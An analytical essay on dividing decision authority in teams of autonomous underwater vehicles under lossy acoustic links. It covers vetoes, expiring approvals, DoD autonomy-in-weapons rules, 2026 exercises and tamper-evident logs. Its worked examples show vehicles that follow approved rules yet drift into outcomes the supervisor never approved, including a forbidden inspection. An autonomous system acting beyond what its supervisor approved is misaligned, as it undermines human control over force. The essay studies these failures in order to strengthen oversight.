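A vehicle that waits at an agreed place after a long silence is carrying out a decision its supervisor made before the dive. Most of a team's decisions are harder to trace to a person. Suppose vehicle 2 of the example team finds a contact, and vehicle 3, which has a camera, would have to leave its lane to inspect the contact. The table compares four ways to divide authority for that detour.

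| Arrangement | Who proposes the inspection | Who can stop it | If the deciding member falls silent | What reaches the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person commands each vehicle | Vehicle 2 or the supervisor | The supervisor, by sending no order | Vehicles keep to their last orders | Every proposal that leads to an order |
| One vehicle leads | The leader | The leader, or the supervisor by an abort | Followers need a rule set before the dive | Status reports, while the leader is working |
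| Leadership passes on | The current leader | The current leader, or the supervisor if the order survives the handover | The next in line takes over | The same, plus news of the handover if it arrives |
| All vehicles are peers | Any vehicle | The supervisor, if the veto reaches every vehicle that might go | The others continue | Whatever the relay overhears |

### A person commands each vehicle

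Under direct command, vehicle 2's report and the order to vehicle 3 each get through half the time. If the relay transmits last in each cycle and the supervisor answers within 20 seconds, vehicle 3 receives its order an average of two and a quarter minutes after vehicle 2's first broadcast. In one case in nine, it takes more than four and a half minutes.

The Royal Navy (2025) reported that operators at an exercise in Australia had controlled its uncrewed submarine Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, so distance alone does not prevent remote control. But they were controlling only one vehicle, and each vehicle added to a team needs its own orders.

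Rypkema, Schmidt and Fischell (2021), in *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation*, commanded a group of vehicles using very little data. In river tests, three small vehicles steered relative to a single acoustic beacon, which broadcast one of four prepared signals every second. Each vehicle had an accurate clock and a small array of hydrophones, so it could calculate the beacon's distance and direction from one signal. The operators moved the whole group by moving the beacon, and gave commands by choosing which signal it broadcast. Each vehicle had its own programmed response to each signal, designed to fit with those of its teammates.

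With four possible signals, each broadcast carries only two bits, but the beacon repeats the command every second, so a vehicle is unlikely to miss it. If a vehicle lost half the signals at random, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten signals take ten seconds, whereas ten of the example team's relay slots take more than eight minutes. The vehicles send nothing back, so an operator with only the beacon could not tell whether a command had arrived. The researchers used a second acoustic positioning system to check where the vehicles had gone.

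### One vehicle leads

In Durrant and colleagues' research fleet, the lead vehicle polls two followers and can check on both within eight seconds. The only order the operator gives is to abort.

An operator who objects to one inspection can prevent it only by aborting the mission, and will probably hesitate to do so. Durrant and colleagues plan to add orders to follow waypoints, surface and loiter. The loiter order would be especially useful because it would let the operator hold a vehicle in place while deciding.

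A vehicle's response to an abort matters as much as whether the order arrives. Surfacing is sensible in a Utah lake but dangerous under ice or in a shipping lane. The abort should also override any later message from a teammate, because a leader that missed the abort could order the vehicle to resume its mission. As with a recall order, the supervisor may not know for some time which vehicles have received the abort.

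If the leader fails, polling stops, so a single fault ends the operator's status reports from the whole fleet. The vehicles are slightly buoyant, so one that loses power or control floats up. A working follower needs another rule, such as surfacing after several minutes without being polled.

Some leaders determine where a follower goes but do not have to choose between tasks. Rypkema and colleagues describe a 2012 trial in Lisbon in which two lead vehicles sent their headings to a follower, which measured its range to both and kept its position between them. In a 2010 trial in the Tyrrhenian Sea, a follower trailed a leader while both adjusted their own depth to stay in a thermocline, a layer where the temperature changes quickly with depth. Their modems also connected them to a command centre on a ship.

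### A successor takes over

Suppose vehicle 1 leads and vehicle 2 is next in line. None of the fleets described so far has a published sea trial of such a handover, but the loss rate makes it hard to choose how long vehicle 2 should wait before taking over. If it takes over after five cycles without hearing from vehicle 1, random losses alone will cause a false handover about every 52 minutes. With a limit of ten cycles, this happens only about every 28 hours, but after a real failure the team has no leader for more than eight minutes. On the worst link off La Spezia, even the ten-cycle limit would cause a false handover about every 15 minutes.

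After a false handover, the team has two leaders. A majority rule prevents most false handovers, because vehicles 3 and 4 must both agree before vehicle 2 can take over. The rule also delays the handover when the leader really has failed.

The supervisor's orders can get lost when leadership changes. Suppose the supervisor forbids the inspection, vehicle 1 acknowledges the first broadcast, and the relay stops repeating it. There is an even chance that vehicle 2 missed the order. If vehicle 1 then fails, vehicle 2 takes over and may send vehicle 3 on the forbidden inspection. The relay therefore has to repeat every prohibition until each possible successor has acknowledged it. Designers can also limit a new leader to completing tasks already assigned until the relay confirms its role.

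### All vehicles are peers

In a team of peers, vehicle 2 announces the contact and vehicle 3 wins the inspection with the highest bid. A teammate can outbid vehicle 3, but bids are based only on how well placed each vehicle is to do the inspection, and no one considers whether it should happen.

A veto is also harder to deliver to peers than to a leader. Over five cycles, the relay has a 97% chance of reaching a single leader but only an 88% chance of reaching all four peers. If vehicle 3 receives the veto and drops the contact but vehicle 4 misses the veto, vehicle 4 may find the contact unclaimed and go instead. The veto should therefore apply to the contact and not to a particular vehicle. The software could treat it as a bid that no vehicle can beat, which the vehicles would pass on with their other bids.

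There is little field evidence for peer decisions. Rypkema and colleagues describe trials in 2013 and 2014 in which two vehicles exchanged position estimates for an acoustic tag, of the kind used to track marine life, and each combined the other's estimate with its own. The vehicles acted as equals, but neither had to give up a task to the other.

### What the approval covers

A supervisor can approve a mission, an area, a type of target or a single engagement, meaning action against one particular object. In a mine hunt, the supervisor might approve a search of a marked square of a harbour until 18:00 and allow the vehicles to inspect anything the software rates as a likely mine. Destroying one of those objects would need separate approval.

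These approvals depend on different information. An area limit works only if the vehicles can determine their positions. Approval for a type of target is only as reliable as the software's classification of each object. A person considers the particular object only when approving a single engagement, and even then may have little information about it. In the example team's format, a contact report contains a position, an age and a confidence in steps of 5%. The sonar image behind it would take days to send over the acoustic link, so unless a vehicle surfaces to transmit it, the supervisor has to decide whether to approve the destruction of contact 14 from the report alone.

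The approval also has to stay valid until it arrives. A delay of two and a quarter minutes makes no difference for a mine on the seabed, but a submarine at 5 m/s moves about 700 metres in that time. For a submarine, the approval therefore has to refer to a track, and it is valid only as long as the software keeps that track on the same target.

### Rules on human judgment

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, though some types need approval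 from senior officials. The article also criticizes the phrase "in the loop" because it implies continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It places the human judgment before deployment, when someone authorizes the use of force.

Two of the directive's provisions matter most for vehicles out of contact. The first requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The second, which dates from the directive's first version in 2012, covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed craft and loses communication, it must not select new targets on its own.

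The 2023 directive may already be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

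Allied and international rules are no more specific than the American wording. British policy published in 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference was scheduled for November 2026. Campaigners want regulation or a ban, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A new treaty would bind only the countries that accepted it, and acceptance would take time. For now, a naval team's limits come from national policy and the existing law of war.

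### Whether rules for one weapon fit a team

The directive is written for a weapon system with an operator, but in a team, one vehicle may detect the target, another may track it and a third may carry the weapon.

Suppose the operator selects track 7, a submarine, and vehicle 3 is armed. The link to the relay then fails, and the team's software merges track 7 with the track of a nearby wreck. If vehicle 3 attacks track 7, the weapon may hit something the operator never chose, even though no vehicle has selected a new target. To rule this out, vehicle 3 would have to store the track as it was when the operator selected it, and treat any later merged track as a new target that needs approval.

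It is also harder to say when communication has been lost. Vehicle 3 may have received nothing from the relay for ten minutes but still get regular packets from vehicle 2, including one that passes on a target selection from the operator. Vehicle 3 can safely act on that selection only if it can check where the selection came from. The relay could add an expiry time to the selection and an authentication tag made with a key that only the relay and vehicle 3 share.

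Testing is another problem. In its summary of the directive, the Department of Defense requires a weapon to have been shown to work "under realistic conditions". The example team has 20 one-way links, so a single cycle can produce about a million combinations of received and lost packets. Each combination can leave the vehicles with different information, and tests can cover only a small sample. A weapon that passes tests on its own may still attack the wrong object when teammates supply its targets.

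CSIS argues that the whole kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it, should count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions but prefers to update the existing ones. The CSIS proposal suits a team of vehicles better because it would extend the rules to unarmed vehicles whose target tracks lead to an attack. Its weakness is that it could also cover nearly every sensor a navy owns, and reviewers would have to decide which ones to examine.

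### What people controlled in the 2026 exercises

Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a press release from the defence company Anduril, describes a 2026 exercise held by Britain, Australia and the United States in which software raised the alarm and a person decided how to respond. A sonar system on the seabed detected an underwater vehicle playing the intruder, and within seconds its track appeared on an operator's screen in the US Navy's Unmanned Operations Center. The track passed through Anduril's seabed node, the company's battle management software and the Navy's command-and-control system. The release gives no false-alarm rate and does not specify the physical link that carried the track up from the seabed. Anduril also argues that harbours need defences that respond "at machine speed", which would leave the operator less to decide.

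Naval Today's report on Lanternfish quotes Royal Navy Commodore Marcus Rose, who called such events a chance to test how well the allies' forces work together. The report describes six weeks of surveillance and training in Virginia, Washington and waters off southwestern Australia, but does not describe vehicles making decisions together.

The October demonstration in California came closer to an attack by a team. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) gives the companies' account, in which an uncrewed boat launched several underwater vehicles that made simulated attacks on surface targets beyond the horizon. A second demonstration paired an underwater vehicle with a small aircraft that divers can release underwater. The aircraft flies towards the target and relays information to the vehicle, which can then head for the target too. The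 account calls the runs successful but does not state who approved each attack, whether the underwater vehicles exchanged messages or how anyone could have stopped them. The companies integrated, tested and demonstrated the systems within 48 hours, which is long enough to show that the parts work together but not to find out how a team behaves when packets are lost.

*REPMUS 26* (Cazalet, 2026) describes an above-water attack by more than 60 uncrewed boats and aircraft on a Portuguese frigate, which had up to 30 of its own as escorts. Captain Caldeira de Carvalho, who runs the Portuguese Navy's experimentation centre, said the attacking aircraft located the frigate and guided the boats towards it. Nine command systems shared one feed, so that "everyone has the same picture". A submerged team has no such feed, and its commanders would have to work with whatever the relay had received. The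 navy did not discuss the result of the attack.

The torpedo launch from Excalibur involved a single vehicle. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that it took place on 13 September at a British test range in Scotland. The US Navy said the work focused on the interfaces between the torpedo and the vehicle. The British government called it a major step towards autonomous undersea strike. An interface test shows that the weapon can leave the vehicle, but not how a person would authorize the shot or call it off.

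### Peer control or a human veto

Peer control is most attractive when contact is scarce. The War on the Rocks article argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A team of peers also has no leader for an opponent to find and destroy. The vehicles may also have information that the supervisor lacks. In the Hawaiian trial, only Aku's own readings showed that it was still in its layer.

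These are good reasons to let peers search, follow a target and divide up tasks, since mistakes there mostly waste time. They are much weaker reasons to let peers attack. Having no leader does not help a team identify a target, and peers can make a false track look well supported by repeating it to each other.

The case for a human veto rests partly on accountability and partly on information that only the supervisor can have. The supervisor may know that a ceasefire began an hour ago, which sonar cannot detect, or that the submarine the vehicles are following is friendly, which they may have no way to tell. Critics can reply that a veto is of little use over a link that loses half its packets. If the relay has three cycles to stop vehicle 3 over such a link, the veto fails to arrive one time in eight. On the worst link off La Spezia, it fails three times in four, and an opponent can block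 it completely by jamming.

This objection holds when a veto must reach the vehicle to stop it, but not when the vehicle needs approval before it acts. In that case, lost packets prevent the attack instead of letting it proceed. Requiring approval is the better design for any action the team cannot undo.

Requiring human approval lets some targets escape. Suppose a submarine stays within reach for five minutes after vehicle 2's first report. If the supervisor answers within 20 seconds, the approval reaches vehicle 3 in time in 94% of cases. This falls to 50% if the supervisor takes three minutes to decide, and to zero under continuous jamming. Supporters of peer control can fairly object that an opponent would take advantage of this.

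A navy at war may decide it cannot accept those losses. It can then approve a type of target in advance, for a limited time and in an area it has kept clear of its own submarines. A person still makes that decision, but before anyone knows what the team will find. Mines seldom require advance approval, because a mine will usually still be there when the approval arrives.

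## How far team decisions can move from what a supervisor approved

An approval given before the dive stays fixed while the mission changes, so drift can build up even if every vehicle follows its rules. No single number describes drift well. It helps to measure three things separately:

- information age, here the age of the supervisor's newest report
- plan difference, the number of tasks that have moved to another vehicle since the approval
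- disagreement among the vehicles, for instance the distance between two estimates of the same submarine's position

Each can be large while the others are small, as in these cases with six approved tasks.

| Situation | Information age | Plan difference | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relay fails for two hours, but every vehicle keeps to the approved plan | 2 hours | 0 of 6 tasks | None |
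| The vehicles have just traded all six tasks, and everyone, including the relay, has the new list | Under a minute | 6 of 6 tasks | None |
| Every vehicle is doing its approved tasks, but vehicles 1 and 2 place the same submarine 3 km apart | Under a minute | 0 of 6 tasks | 3 km |

When the vehicles trade tasks, the supervisor knows what they are doing but has not approved it. A disagreement about where the submarine is causes no immediate problem, but an order to close in would send the vehicles to different places.

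The supervisor can always calculate the information age from the relay's clock, but the other two measures require the vehicles to report more than their positions. Two bits can identify one of four vehicles, so with a fixed list of six tasks, a vehicle can send its record of which vehicle has each task in 12 bits, or 5% of a packet. If all four vehicles do this, the supervisor can compare their lists with the approved plan and with each other.

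### Average information age

*The Age of Information* (2016) calculates the average from a graph in which the age rises steadily until a report arrives and then drops. The average age is the area under the graph divided by the time covered. If travel time is ignored, each gap of length Y between received reports adds a triangle with an area of Y²/2. For reports sent every T seconds that each arrive with probability p, independently of the others, this gives

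average age = E[Y²] / (2E[Y]) = T(1/p − 1/2)

where E stands for the average. For the example team's relay, the result is 50 × (2 − 0.5), the same 75 seconds as between teammates. At the 9% reception rate measured off La Spezia, it would be almost nine minutes.

More detailed reports are older on average. Suppose a vehicle spreads a report over two packets, and the relay needs both. A new report then starts every 100 seconds and arrives complete a quarter of the time. Its first half is 50 seconds old when the second arrives. This doubles the detail but raises the average age to 400 seconds, more than five times that of a one-packet report. *Timely Updates over an Erasure Channel* (2017) describes a related trade-off for updates that include spare symbols to make up for lost ones. Adding spare symbols reduces the number of failed updates but makes each update take longer to send.

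### Two hours without the relay

If the relay fails for two hours, a submarine moving at 5 m/s may be anywhere within 36 km of its last reported position, an area of about 4,100 km². The vehicles may not know where it is either, because at 1.5 m/s they can travel only 10.8 km in that time. A submarine that moved straight away from them would be about 25 km ahead. If the team still has a track after two hours, either the submarine has slowed down or changed course, or the vehicles are now tracking something else, and the supervisor can't tell which.

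The plan may also have changed. Six tasks can be assigned to four vehicles in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, and the supervisor saw one of them. If the order of each vehicle's tasks also matters, there are 60,480 possible plans.

These counts do not measure harm. If all four vehicles carry the same camera, all 4,096 assignments lead to the same six inspections, and the supervisor has little reason to prefer one. The assignment matters more if only one vehicle carries explosives, or if one has a much worse position estimate. The counts also leave out any tasks the team has added.

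The average information age can hide such an outage. In a 12-hour mission with one two-hour failure, the average is about 11 minutes, even though the age is 75 seconds for ten hours and climbs to 7,200 seconds during the other two. A relay specification should therefore also set a maximum age.

### Three permitted steps to an unwanted ping

Suppose a covert team is mapping wrecks and listening for submarines. Before the dive, the supervisor approved four rules:

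1. A vehicle may keep working while its estimated position error is below 100 metres.
2. The software may merge two tracks if they pass the usual distance test, with d² below 9.2.
3. A vehicle may take over a task from a teammate whose battery is low.
4. Vehicles may ping objects classified as wrecks, but may only listen to objects classified as submarines.

Vehicle 2 has a track of a wreck, and vehicle 1 has a track of a submarine that has stopped 900 metres east of the wreck. Each track has a standard deviation of 200 metres in every direction. With accurate positions, d² would be 900² / (200² + 200²), or 10.1, and the tracks would stay separate. But vehicle 2's position estimate is 60 metres too far east, so the tracks appear to be 840 metres apart. This reduces d² to 8.8, and the software merges the tracks. It classifies the merged track as a wreck because most of the contacts came from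 the wreck.

Vehicle 2 is due to measure the wreck. It has recorded machinery noise nearby, and its software would check those recordings before it pinged. When its battery runs low, vehicle 4 takes over. Vehicle 4 has received only the merged track, not the recordings, so it travels to about 420 metres from the submarine and pings without that check, which alerts the submarine's crew that someone is there.

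Every step followed its rule, but nobody had considered a ping beside a submarine. The tracks would have stayed separate if the position error had been 40 metres instead of 60, and the recorded noise would have prevented the ping if there had been no change of vehicle.

All three measures of drift could be small at that moment. The supervisor's reports may be only 75 seconds old, only one task has moved, and all four vehicles may have the same merged track. The measures show how outdated the supervisor's information is, but a small difference can still have serious consequences.

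Xu and colleagues divide failures of underwater robots into errors of belief, physical control and coordination. They argue that errors spread between these layers and grow, so fixing one layer may not be enough. Their review explains how this can happen but does not measure how often it does. Testing each rule on its own would miss the unwanted ping, but even ten rules form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test.

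A more practical safeguard is to attach the restriction to the action. If a merged track kept the stricter of the two original tracks' limits, vehicle 4 would only have listened, and the wreck would have gone unmeasured for as long as the software associated it with a submarine.

### Approving limits instead of plans

If a supervisor approves a list of tasks and leaves the vehicles to divide them up, that one approval covers all 4,096 assignments. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) describes a simulated team in which the operator approved the tasks and the aircraft decided which of them would do each one.

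The same system set narrower limits on other actions. Each time an aircraft revisited a target to track it, the operator had to approve the next visit as part of a new schedule. An armed aircraft could engage a target only if a second aircraft was tracking it too, and a person had to confirm every weapon launch.

Geographic limits reduce the area an underwater vehicle can search, because it has to allow for error in its own position. Staying 100 metres inside the approved boundary removes 36% of a square one kilometre wide, but only 4% of a square ten kilometres wide. The vehicle also has to ignore a promising contact just outside the boundary.

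### Approvals that expire

An approval that expires limits drift even if no further packets arrive. Suppose the relay renews the team's permission to follow a submarine in every 50-second cycle, and a vehicle stops following after a set number of missed renewals. The table shows what happens during a two-hour relay failure, and how often random packet losses would wrongly end a single vehicle's permission while the relay is working.

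| Missed renewals before permission ends | Farthest the submarine can have moved | Share of the two hours without permission | Average time to a mistaken expiry, half of packets lost | Average time to a mistaken expiry, 91% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (5 min) | 1.5 km | 96% | 1 h 45 min | 7 min |
| 12 (10 min) | 3 km | 92% | 4.7 days | 19 min |
| 36 (30 min) | 9 km | 75% | Practically never | 4.4 hours |
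| 72 (60 min) | 18 km | 50% | Practically never | 5.7 days |

For the example team, ten minutes is a reasonable time limit on permission to follow a submarine. On a link as bad as the worst one off La Spezia, that limit would interrupt the vehicle three times an hour. The limit can be much longer for a seabed search, where an outdated permission does less harm.

The expiry time should count from when the supervisor issued the approval. If it counted from when a vehicle received the approval, vehicles could keep an old one valid by relaying it to each other.

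A vehicle whose permission has expired can surface to ask for a new one. But with a 30-minute limit, four vehicles would surface up to 16 times in two hours, and an opponent might see a vehicle any time it surfaces. An opponent can also force the team to stop following by jamming the relay, which is a weakness of any rule triggered by silence.

### Requiring agreement and banning changes

A team can require two vehicles to detect a target before either acts on it. If each vehicle misclassifies 5% of objects, and their errors are independent, both misclassify the same object only 0.25% of the time. However, the team also misses more targets. If each vehicle has a 60% chance of detecting a target while it is within reach, at least one detects it in 84% of cases, but both do in only 36%, and the second report must also get through before either vehicle can act.

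This rule would not have prevented the ping if the software had counted copies of the merged track as agreement, so each vehicle has to support the classification with contacts from its own sensors.

The supervisor can also ban certain changes while the team is out of contact. If the vehicles may reassign at most one of the six tasks, the number of possible assignments falls from 4,096 to 19. If they may reassign two, it falls to 154. But two vehicles that have not received each other's packets may each make a change, believing it is the only one. To prevent this, the supervisor can give one vehicle sole authority to approve the change before the dive begins. If that vehicle is out of range, the team cannot use its one change. And if another vehicle fails with two unfinished tasks, the team can reassign only one of them, so the other stays undone.

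### More relays

A second relay shortens the time without contact. If it only listens, and its losses are independent of the first relay's, the supervisor would receive 75% of each vehicle's reports, and their average age would fall from 75 to 42 seconds. The gain is much larger if the first relay has a bad link. If the first receives 9% of packets and the second receives half, the average age falls from almost nine minutes to 67 seconds.

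Australia and the United States tested Rock Lobster, a portable relay for underwater acoustic messages, off Hawaii in July 2026, during the naval exercise RIMPAC. They deployed it with an uncrewed surface vessel called Lightfish. *Sea floor missions build understanding* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) reports that the trials showed Australian and American acoustic systems could work together. The trials also connected Australian acoustic communications to American command-and-control systems, which is the link a supervisor would need.

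None of the public accounts gives the relay's range, data rate or share of packets delivered. Seapower Magazine's *L3Harris’ “Rock Lobster” Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (2026) is a press release from the manufacturer that calls the test successful but gives no figures. The exercise therefore shows that the systems can connect, but not how much a relay would reduce the age of the information. A year earlier, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that Australia, Britain, the United States and Japan used acoustic messages to give an underwater vehicle tasks at sea.

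In the RIMPAC trials, operators also kept the riskier task under direct control. An underwater vehicle searched the seabed for objects, while operators used a remotely operated vehicle to inspect and handle them at depths of up to 3,000 metres. This leaves little room for the riskier task to drift from what the supervisor approved, but it requires a support ship nearby. A surface relay is easier to hide than a ship, though an opponent could still find it. With a relay, the supervisor learns sooner that the vehicles have changed their plan, but the vehicles are still free to change it.

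### When limits are too wide

Critics can object that if the limits are wide enough, almost any outcome counts as approved. The unwanted ping supports this objection, because it broke none of the four rules but the supervisor would never have agreed to it.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the limits rule out. A list of six inspections allows 4,096 assignments, but it rules out inspecting a seventh object or destroying any of them. The supervisor therefore has real control if they do not mind which vehicle does what. Permission to "investigate anything suspicious" within 10 km rules out very little, because the vehicles' software determines what is suspicious.

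Supervisors can test limits before the dive by reviewing the worst outcomes those limits allow. Engineers would simulate the mission many times with the real rules and realistic packet loss, then show the supervisor the most harmful results. If the supervisor would refuse any of them, the limits are too wide. If 300 random runs contain no unacceptable outcome, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of simulated missions would have one. Lowering that figure to 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs, which is too many for a person to review, so software has to select the ones to show.

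The test can reveal only failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulator never merges tracks wrongly, no number of runs will show the ping beside the submarine. The critics are therefore right that staying within the limits does not prove that a person approved the result. Limits give a supervisor control over outcomes the supervisor could reasonably have foreseen.

### How people supervise with old information

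In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated ground robots around a square 100 metres wide to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. Each person did the task three times, in random order: without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

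| Condition | Targets found | Area covered where targets were most common | Commands given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 1.47 m²/s | 27.81 |
| 10 s each way | 16.71 | 0.98 m²/s | 17.76 |
| 10 s each way, with prediction | 18.86 | 1.24 m²/s | 18.86 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found by 16%, and the predictive display recovered about two thirds of the loss. The delay also helped slightly, because people waited longer between commands, which gave the robots time to settle on a common heading and stay together.

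The display projected each robot's heading and speed up to 20 seconds ahead, which works well for robots that keep following the last order. For a team that reassigns its own tasks, a prediction based on the approved plan could make matters worse, because it would show the vehicles where the supervisor expects them to be and hide the plan difference.

Much shorter delays can also affect people who control robots directly. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), 20 students used robots to move objects while their screens updated continuously or at intervals of up to 2.5 seconds. With slower updates, they took longer, reported a heavier workload and waited longer between actions. Two stopped before finishing all the trials, and 11 others said 2.5 seconds was the longest interval they could tolerate.

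The students then worked in ten pairs, with updates every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. When partners had different update rates, the one with slower updates reported understanding the robots' status less well and trusting the system less. The researchers concluded that this partner would fall out of the loop. A naval team could have the same problem if an officer on a nearby ship and another on shore supervised it, and one had older information than the other.

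Southern's simulation is closer to the example team, with four aircraft and a ground station. It covered 3,780 ten-minute missions, with delays of 0 to 10 seconds on each link and three network layouts. A computer model based on 30 people from an earlier experiment replaced the operator. Delay slightly reduced the area searched and the number of targets found, but longer delays soon made little further difference. The time spent tracking targets and the number of hostile targets destroyed kept falling as the delay grew, especially when messages passed from one aircraft to the next around a ring. At the longest delay, a message and its reply took 50 seconds in the ring, as long as one of the example team's cycles. The simulation had no random packet loss, and the model operator did not adapt to the delays as a person might.

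Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning by the operator made up for poor communication. In the earlier experiment, participants performed worse when they were prompted to review the plan every 30 seconds than when they were prompted every 45 or 120 seconds. They also received messages with outside intelligence, such as that all unknown targets in one part of the map were friendly. Based on their responses, Southern assumed in the model that operators act correctly on 70% of these messages, but on only 40% when they review the plan every 30 seconds. Frequent requests for approval can distract a supervisor from information that the vehicles may not have, such as news of a ceasefire.

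The people in that experiment took an average of four seconds to confirm a weapon launch. Confirming was always the right answer, so the result does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong target.

None of these experiments used underwater vehicles, and participants never worked with reports more than 10 seconds old. The results support using short prompts sparingly and displaying each report's age, but they don't show how someone would judge a team after two hours of silence.

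### The missing sea trial

None of the sea trials and exercises described so far measured the gap between what a team decided and what its supervisor believed it had decided, and no other published trial appears to have done so. The 2006 glider experiment in Monterey Bay came closest, because it compared predicted and actual surfacing positions. But the gliders made no joint decisions underwater, so the comparison measured the effect of currents and navigation errors.

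Xu and colleagues note that underwater robotics has no standard procedure for field evaluation, which makes trials hard to compare. In a simple first trial, four vehicles could divide six harmless inspections among themselves while the crew switched the relay off for set periods of 10 minutes to two hours. Just before the relay came back on each time, the supervisor would write down where they believed each vehicle was and which tasks they believed it had. The crew could then compare those answers with the vehicles' own task lists.

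## Reconstructing what the team decided and why

After a trial, the vehicles' task lists might show that vehicle 3 took over an inspection, but not why. It may have done so because of a packet that another vehicle sent, or because a packet never arrived, so one vehicle's log is not enough to explain a joint decision.

Suppose the vehicles may inspect any contact that two of them have detected, unless the supervisor forbids it. Vehicle 1 reports contact 14. The supervisor knows that divers are working there and forbids the inspection, but vehicle 3 goes anyway. Vehicle 4 is out of range throughout. Vehicle 2 never returns, so investigators have only three logs.

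| Time | Packet | Vehicle 1's log | Vehicle 3's log | Relay's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Vehicle 1 reports contact 14 | Sent | Nothing | Received |
| 10:00:40 | The relay forbids the inspection | Received | Nothing | Sent |
| 10:01:00 | Vehicle 2 reports that it and vehicle 1 have both detected contact 14 | Nothing | Received | Nothing |
| 10:01:10 | Vehicle 3 announces the inspection and leaves its lane | Received | Sent | Nothing |
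| 10:01:30 | The relay repeats the order | Received | Nothing | Sent |
| 10:01:50 | Vehicle 2 acknowledges the order | Received | Nothing | Nothing |

Contact 14 is 200 metres away, so vehicle 3 reaches it at about 10:03:23. By then it has missed the order four times, which happens one time in 16 at the team's loss rate. Vehicle 1's log alone suggests that vehicle 3 disobeyed an order, but vehicle 3's log contains no order.

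### What each vehicle has to record

To explain a decision like this one, investigators need each vehicle to record:

- every packet it sent or received, byte for byte, with the time and the measured range, including packets it rejected
- every time slot in which it expected a packet and received nothing
- its position estimate, tracks and task list before and after each packet
- the options it compared, their scores and the rule that decided between them
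- the approvals and prohibitions it held, with their issue and expiry times
- its software version, settings and message definitions
- its sensor data, clock corrections and any random numbers it used

Storage doesn't limit what the example team can reconstruct, because a day's data fits on a memory card. The team's five transmitters together send about 276 kilobytes a day, and raw images from the small sonar described earlier, at one every five seconds, would add about 4 gigabytes.

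Existing vehicles keep part of this record. In a log published by MBARI (2025), one component reports a missing drop weight, which a vehicle releases to float up in an emergency. Another component flags a hardware fault 49 milliseconds later, and the vehicle aborts its mission about nine seconds after that. A glider log from Rutgers (2025) gives the time and mission of the glider's last abort. Entries like these help engineers find a fault in one vehicle, but to explain vehicle 3's detour, they would also need the packets and the options that vehicle compared.

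Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, links the entries in a chain, so that each contains a fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) calculated from the one before. In tests on simulated robot data, this method detected all 412 entries that Li had deliberately corrupted, and it made the log only 1.72% larger. But someone who holds the vehicle could rewrite the whole chain. To guard against this, the vehicle could broadcast the latest fingerprint once an hour for its teammates to store. Sending 16 bytes of the fingerprint would take half a packet, or 0.7% of the vehicle's capacity. The four bytes that are enough for an authentication tag underwater would be too few here, because a forger could test billions of altered logs on a computer ashore.

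### Merging the logs

Investigators can sort most entries by time because the vehicles' clocks differ by milliseconds, while their time slots start ten seconds apart. A faulty clock usually produces detectable errors, such as a packet that seems to arrive before it was sent.

But the order in time does not show what influenced what. The relay first sent its order 30 seconds before vehicle 3 left its lane, and vehicle 3 may still have had no way of learning of it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a stricter relation for this purpose. Event a "happened before" event b if

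1. both took place on the same vehicle and a came first,
2. a was the sending of a packet and b was its receipt, or
3. a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events cannot have influenced each other through the packets, whatever the clocks show.

Vector clocks make it possible to calculate whether one event happened before another. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates them to work by Mattern in 1989. Each member of the team keeps a counter for every member, adds one to its own counter at each event, and sends all the counters with every packet. For each counter, a receiver keeps the higher of its stored value and the value in the packet, then adds one to its own counter. One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher than the other event's and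 at least one is lower.

The table gives the counters for vehicles 1, 2 and 3 and the relay, in that order. Only sending and receiving count as events, and vehicle 3's announcement and departure count as one event.

| Event | If vehicle 2 missed the first order | If vehicle 2 received it |
|---|---|---|
| The relay sends the order | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| Vehicle 2 sends its report | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 2) |
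| Vehicle 3 leaves its lane | (1, 2, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 2, 2) |

In the first case, the order and the departure are concurrent. In the second, the order happened before the departure, because vehicle 2 could have passed it on. This happened-before relation shows only that the order could have influenced the departure. Vehicle 2's report did not mention the order in either case.

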